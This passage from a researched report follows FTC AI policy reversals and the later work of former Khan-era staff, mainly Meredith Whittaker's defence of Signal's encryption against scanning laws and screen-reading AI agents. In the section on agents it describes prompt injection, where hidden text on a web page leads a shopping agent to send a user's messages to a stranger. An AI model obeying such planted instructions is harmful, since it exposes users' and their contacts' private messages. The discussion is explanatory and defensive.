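| Policy statement on biometric information, May 2023 | The FTC has said it is rescinding the statement; the formal notice is unconfirmed |
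| Everalbum order, 2021 | No reported change to the order; the FTC may use the same remedy less often |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | No longer White House policy; available in the Biden administration's web archive |
| Post on open-weights models, July 2024 | Removed from the FTC's site |

The surveillance rule never got beyond its early stages. Venable's review of the FTC's rulemaking, *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission*, lists it as proposed, not final. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The FTC also left the rule out of a 2026 list of eleven rulemakings likely to affect small businesses and other small entities, though that list is not complete. The agency does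 not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

The biometric statement has met more direct opposition. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC said it was rescinding the statement because companies were afraid to innovate in case someone accused their technology of having a "disparate impact". Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. The FTC also said the statement's approach to biometric information went beyond existing law.

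The FTC then rejected the theory altogether in August 2026, announcing it would not bring disparate-impact or "unfair discrimination" claims. The decision affects a central concern of AI Now's early critique, because a face recognition system can work worse for some groups without its developer intending it. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* notes that the agency can still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, and that states and private plaintiffs can use the theory where their own laws allow it. The FTC can also still sue a company that lies about how it uses face scans, because that power comes from Congress, not from the biometric statement.

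In September 2026, the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* formally withdrew a separate policy statement, its 2021 guidance on health apps, in a single paragraph. The rescission noted that such guidance generally creates no binding obligations, so companies had little basis for relying on it.

The remedy used against Everalbum may also become rarer. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He was speaking at a conference, not announcing a decision, but the FTC has already revisited one older AI settlement. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that the agency had accused of helping people write false reviews.

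The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was nonbinding. President Biden referred to it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which did give instructions to federal agencies, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The removal of the open-weights post is harder to explain as a change of policy, because the White House shared the post's main conclusion. The Trump administration had endorsed open-weights models in its AI action plan in July 2025. According to Gizmodo, which cited WIRED, the FTC took down at least three posts on AI by Khan's staff that year, including that one and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* says the agency gave no explanation.

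## What have they done since, at Signal, AI Now and elsewhere?

Whittaker left the FTC in 2022 to become president of Signal, where she opposes AI agents that can read a user's screen and laws that would weaken encryption. Kak and Myers West went back to run AI Now, which has since moved towards public campaigning. Richardson became a lawyer at Mastercard.

### Whittaker's job at Signal

Whittaker had been on the board since 2020 when she became Signal's first president on 12 September 2022. She was to work alongside the chief executive. In *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022), she listed her main duties as guiding strategy, keeping the organisation financially sustainable and improving its public communications.

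She said the move continued her work on "the surveillance business model", in which companies make money from information about their users. She had spent years criticising that model, and at Signal she would have to keep a large service running without it.

Signal's app encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's device has the key to read it, so the Signal servers that carry the message can't. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, uses the same encryption protocol. The two organisations differ more in what other data they keep. A company that sells advertising can profit from knowing who talks to whom and when, even if it never sees the words. Signal has no such use for those records and has built its service to avoid holding them. When prosecutors have subpoenaed Signal for account data, it has generally been able to give them only the dates the user signed up and last connected.

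Storing so little data protects Signal's users if a government demands user records or a hacker breaks in. But it also rules out advertising, the usual way to fund a free app. Each new user therefore adds to Signal's costs without bringing in advertising revenue, and may never donate.

### What Signal costs and who pays

In November 2023 Whittaker and her colleague Joshua Lund published a breakdown of what Signal spent on infrastructure:

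| Item | Approximate cost per year, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Text messages to confirm new users' phone numbers | $6 million |
| Servers | $2.9 million |
| Bandwidth | $2.8 million |
| Storage | $1.3 million |
| Other services | $0.7 million |
| Total infrastructure | $14 million |

Apart from staff, Signal's largest expense was confirming phone numbers, which is separate from encryption. Signal also spent about $19 million a year on roughly 50 staff. Whittaker and Lund expected it to need about $50 million a year by 2025. Signal's actual spending since that forecast is unconfirmed.

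Signal is a nonprofit that depends on donations, including small ones that users make through the app. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, provided $50 million when he helped set up the Signal Foundation in 2018. Signal is the best-known alternative to the surveillance business model, but Acton's fortune came from selling WhatsApp in 2014 to Facebook, one of the leading companies that use that model. In September 2025 Signal introduced its first paid feature, extra backup storage for $1.99 a month, because storing users' photos and videos is expensive.

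Signal has shown that a messaging app can reach many millions of people without selling their data. Its success is weaker evidence that others could do the same, since few new services will find a donor like Acton.

### Laws that would require scanning

Whittaker has repeatedly said that Signal would leave a country rather than weaken its encryption. She said this in February 2023 about the UK's Online Safety Bill. Parliament passed the bill with a power to require scanning, but ministers said the regulator would not use that power until suitable technology existed, and Signal stayed. In October 2025 she made the same threat to the European Union over its "chat control" proposal.

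The European Commission proposed the law in 2022 to combat child sexual abuse, and its original version covered encrypted messages. A provider that can't read messages on its servers would have to check them on the user's phone, before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The app might compare each photo with a database of known abuse images and report any match. The encryption would still work, but someone other than the sender and recipient would inspect the message. Whittaker argues that nobody can build such a system for the police alone, because criminals and hostile governments would try to use it too, and a government could later add other material to the database.

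Supporters of scanning point to the scale of the abuse. According to anoni.net's Chinese-language account of the negotiations, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), Spain's representative told the other governments that a Spanish group had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down such images, argues that matching known pictures is effective and protects privacy. A coalition of children's groups also wants providers to have permanent permission to look for grooming, where an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

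The TikTok videos show that abuse material is easy to find on services that companies can already inspect, but not that searching private encrypted messages is necessary. Still, Signal can't detect abuse in messages it can't read, and some offenders will choose it for that reason. Whittaker argues that scanning would endanger everyone else, including the journalists and abused people who depend on private messages, but her argument doesn't solve this problem.

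For now, her side is winning in Brussels. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the law. Interim rules that let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages run until April 2028. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported that they still disagreed on important points.

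Signal is doing worse in Canada, where Bill C-22 would give the authorities wider powers to obtain data from communications companies, though it is not a scanning law. The government says the bill requires no backdoors and lets companies refuse any demand that would create a systemic vulnerability, according to anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). Signal doesn't accept that these protections are enough, and one of its vice-presidents repeated in October that it would not comply, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won’t comply*.

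On 3 December the Canadian Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, after rejecting an amendment that would have stopped the government from using that part of the bill to make companies decrypt messages or weaken encryption. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, noted that one senator opposed the amendment both because it would erode powers police had sought for two decades and because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. If the second reason were true, the amendment would not have taken any power from the police. The bill now goes back to the House of Commons. Signal has told committees in both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

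### Why she thinks AI agents undo encryption

Whittaker's newer argument is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across several apps. Encryption protects a message while it travels between phones, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it so that the recipient can read it. Anything that can read the screen at that point can read the message without breaking the encryption.

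An agent is useful because it has this kind of access. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Whittaker discussed a prediction by the head of Microsoft AI that people might let its Copilot assistant do their Christmas shopping by following a family group chat to work out who wanted what. Syzov (2026) recounted in *Мередіт Віттакер* that she answered that Copilot would need her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages, as well as the ability to write to her siblings in her name. She called such agents a backdoor to private data, Constantin (2026) reported in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*.

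"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way in, whereas the phone's owner would have invited Copilot. But that choice would also send Microsoft's assistant messages from the siblings in the group, who hadn't invited it and might never find out.

An agent with this much access can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A shopping agent might visit a page with invisible text instructing it to send the user's recent messages to a stranger. If it obeyed, the stranger would get the messages without attacking Signal. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, that an agent's access to Signal "nullifies our reason for being".

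The last part of her argument is that Apple, Google and Microsoft control the device, because they make the main operating systems on which other apps run. If one of them builds an agent into its system, Signal can't refuse to run alongside it without abandoning that system's users. This is AI Now's critique of concentrated power applied to phones and computers. Whittaker also told Nolan that companies are hurrying to release agents because they have spent so much on AI infrastructure that they need to keep investors happy, and that they are bypassing their own security teams. She offered no evidence from inside the companies, which also have an ordinary commercial reason to release agents if customers want them.

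### How Signal has tried to block them

Signal first acted against Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search what they did earlier. In 2025, Signal set its Windows app to block screenshots by default. It pointed out that Microsoft already kept private browsing windows out of Recall, and argued that private messages deserved the same protection.

On 20 November 2026, in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker announced similar blocks for phones. The iPhone app would now prevent screenshots on iOS 27, and the Android app would do so when it detected an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off, but that exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

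She acknowledged the limits of this protection. An agent might still find messages in files on the device, and Signal has not been able to offer the same protection on Mac computers. Other companies' agents, such as Meta's Muse, can get in through accessibility settings meant for people with disabilities. Blocking screenshots is also crude, since it stops people from capturing their own conversations.

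Whittaker wants operating system companies to give developers a simple way to keep an app's contents away from AI, and to document what their agents collect, which Signal's engineers had spent months investigating themselves. She was "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple were talking to Signal about the issue. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Klosowski (2026) called the new blocks a useful barrier.

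Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that the company's new assistant handles requests on the device or on special servers that neither store the data nor let Apple see it. Whittaker replies that such servers are not a complete solution because the company that runs them still decides how much privacy users get. Her point about control is fair, but if Apple's description is accurate, her warning that agents capture and store messages applies less to Siri than to Recall, which was designed to keep a record.

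Apple has also warned about giving agents too much access. EU competition law may require it to give rival assistants the same access to its devices as Siri, and Apple (2026) objected that attackers could hijack such assistants to steal passwords and other personal data. Apple has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out. Still, the dispute is awkward for AI Now, because opening the iPhone to more assistants would weaken Apple's power but could also expose more private messages. Whittaker's proposal largely avoids this conflict because it would let an app block every assistant, including Apple's.

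Her claim that agents are an "existential threat" to Signal is stronger than the evidence so far. Encryption still stops phone companies, governments and Signal itself from reading messages in transit, and an agent endangers only the conversations it can reach. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *chatgpt gets all up in your imessages* adds that people have always had to trust whoever they were writing to, since the recipient can show a message to somebody else. An agent makes that problem worse because it can pass on a whole history of conversations without its user realising.

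### The Amazon outage

Signal also depends on Amazon, one of the companies Whittaker criticises. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted many websites and apps, including Signal. Many users were surprised to learn that Signal ran on Amazon's servers, and some asked how a service that promised independence from big technology companies could rely on one.

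Whittaker replied that Signal had no realistic alternative. People expect messages and video calls to work instantly anywhere in the world, which takes a global network of data centres that costs billions of dollars to build. Only three or four companies own one. She also pointed out that Amazon can't read the messages, because they are already encrypted when they reach its servers.

Her answer on privacy is convincing, but encryption doesn't keep a service running, and people who depend on Signal in an emergency need it to work as well as to be private. Some other messengers let many independent operators run servers, so one failure affects fewer people, but this makes it harder to update everyone's security at once and to control what each operator records. Signal could also spread more of its work across several cloud companies, but that would cost more and leave it dependent on the same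 small group.

The outage therefore supports Whittaker's account of concentrated power. Signal has been more successful than most of the start-ups she described to Congress in 2019, but, uncomfortably for her, it still has to rent its computing power from one of the same companies.

### AI Now turns to campaigning

Kak and Myers West continued to advise lawmakers after they left the FTC. Kak testified to a House committee in October 2023 and a Senate committee in July 2024, both times on AI and privacy. AI Now has also increasingly addressed the public. In July 2025 it joined labour, consumer and environmental groups in backing a "People's AI Action Plan", published as an alternative to the Trump administration's plan.

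The change makes sense because advisers need officials who want their advice, and the FTC's new leaders were abandoning much of what Khan had begun. AI Now could do more by helping to organise people who were already angry about data centres or automated decisions at work.

AI Now Institute's *Press* page includes staff comments from October and November 2026 on votes against data centres in the midterm elections, Palantir's hiring of a former Democratic senator, OpenAI's political plans and a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety problems from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about human extinction. Whittaker takes a similar view. El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026) describes her as questioning apocalyptic predictions while warning about negligent uses of AI. Both are concerned that talk of distant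 disasters distracts from what companies are doing now, though a person could reasonably worry about both.

AI Now's closest political connection is in New York City. After Zohran Mamdani won the mayoral election in November 2025, Khan became a co-chair of his transition and Kak joined its team of advisers. This was a much looser role than Kak's at the FTC. Mamdani appointed more than 400 people to his transition committees, which made recommendations to the incoming administration.

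On 19 October 2026 AI Now and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers workers and corporate power, held a People's AI Assembly in the city, which they had announced in *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*. Mamdani and Khan appeared, along with the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. Coda Story, a news outlet, described a crowd that spilled onto the balconies and cheered Khan.

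A city policy that came out of these connections is harder to find. A month before the assembly, Mamdani called AI "incredibly alarming", but Edwards (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, found him vague about what the city could do. A mayor can't regulate the companies that build large models the way a federal agency can, but he does have a say over what software the police and other city agencies buy and how they use it, which was the subject of much of AI Now's early research.

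### Richardson at Mastercard

Richardson is now Mastercard's senior counsel for AI, and is the only one of the group known to have moved from government to a large corporation. Her earlier research was on how public bodies use data, and included a paper with Kak on police databases of suspects.

Mastercard handles records of huge numbers of purchases and uses AI to detect fraud, so Richardson, an expert on automated decisions, could do useful work there. She might stop a harmful system before it affected anyone, which an outside critic can rarely do. But a company lawyer's advice is normally confidential, and it is not known whether she has changed anything there.

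Richardson's move also raises the worry that a former official might help a company deal with her old agency, the opposite of the worry Republican senators had about the unpaid consultants. Federal law permanently bars former employees from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they were substantially involved in. There is no public evidence that Richardson has done so.

### The ties that remain

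Whittaker is still chief advisor to Kak's organisation, AI Now. As of late 2026, Kak probably still sits with Whittaker on the board of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the app, but the latest dated confirmation of her seat is from August 2024.

The arrangement helps explain why the two organisations make such similar arguments about AI. It also means that one of the people who oversee Whittaker's work at Signal runs the institute she advises. This is legal and common among small nonprofits, but a board member with no such connection would be better placed to challenge her.
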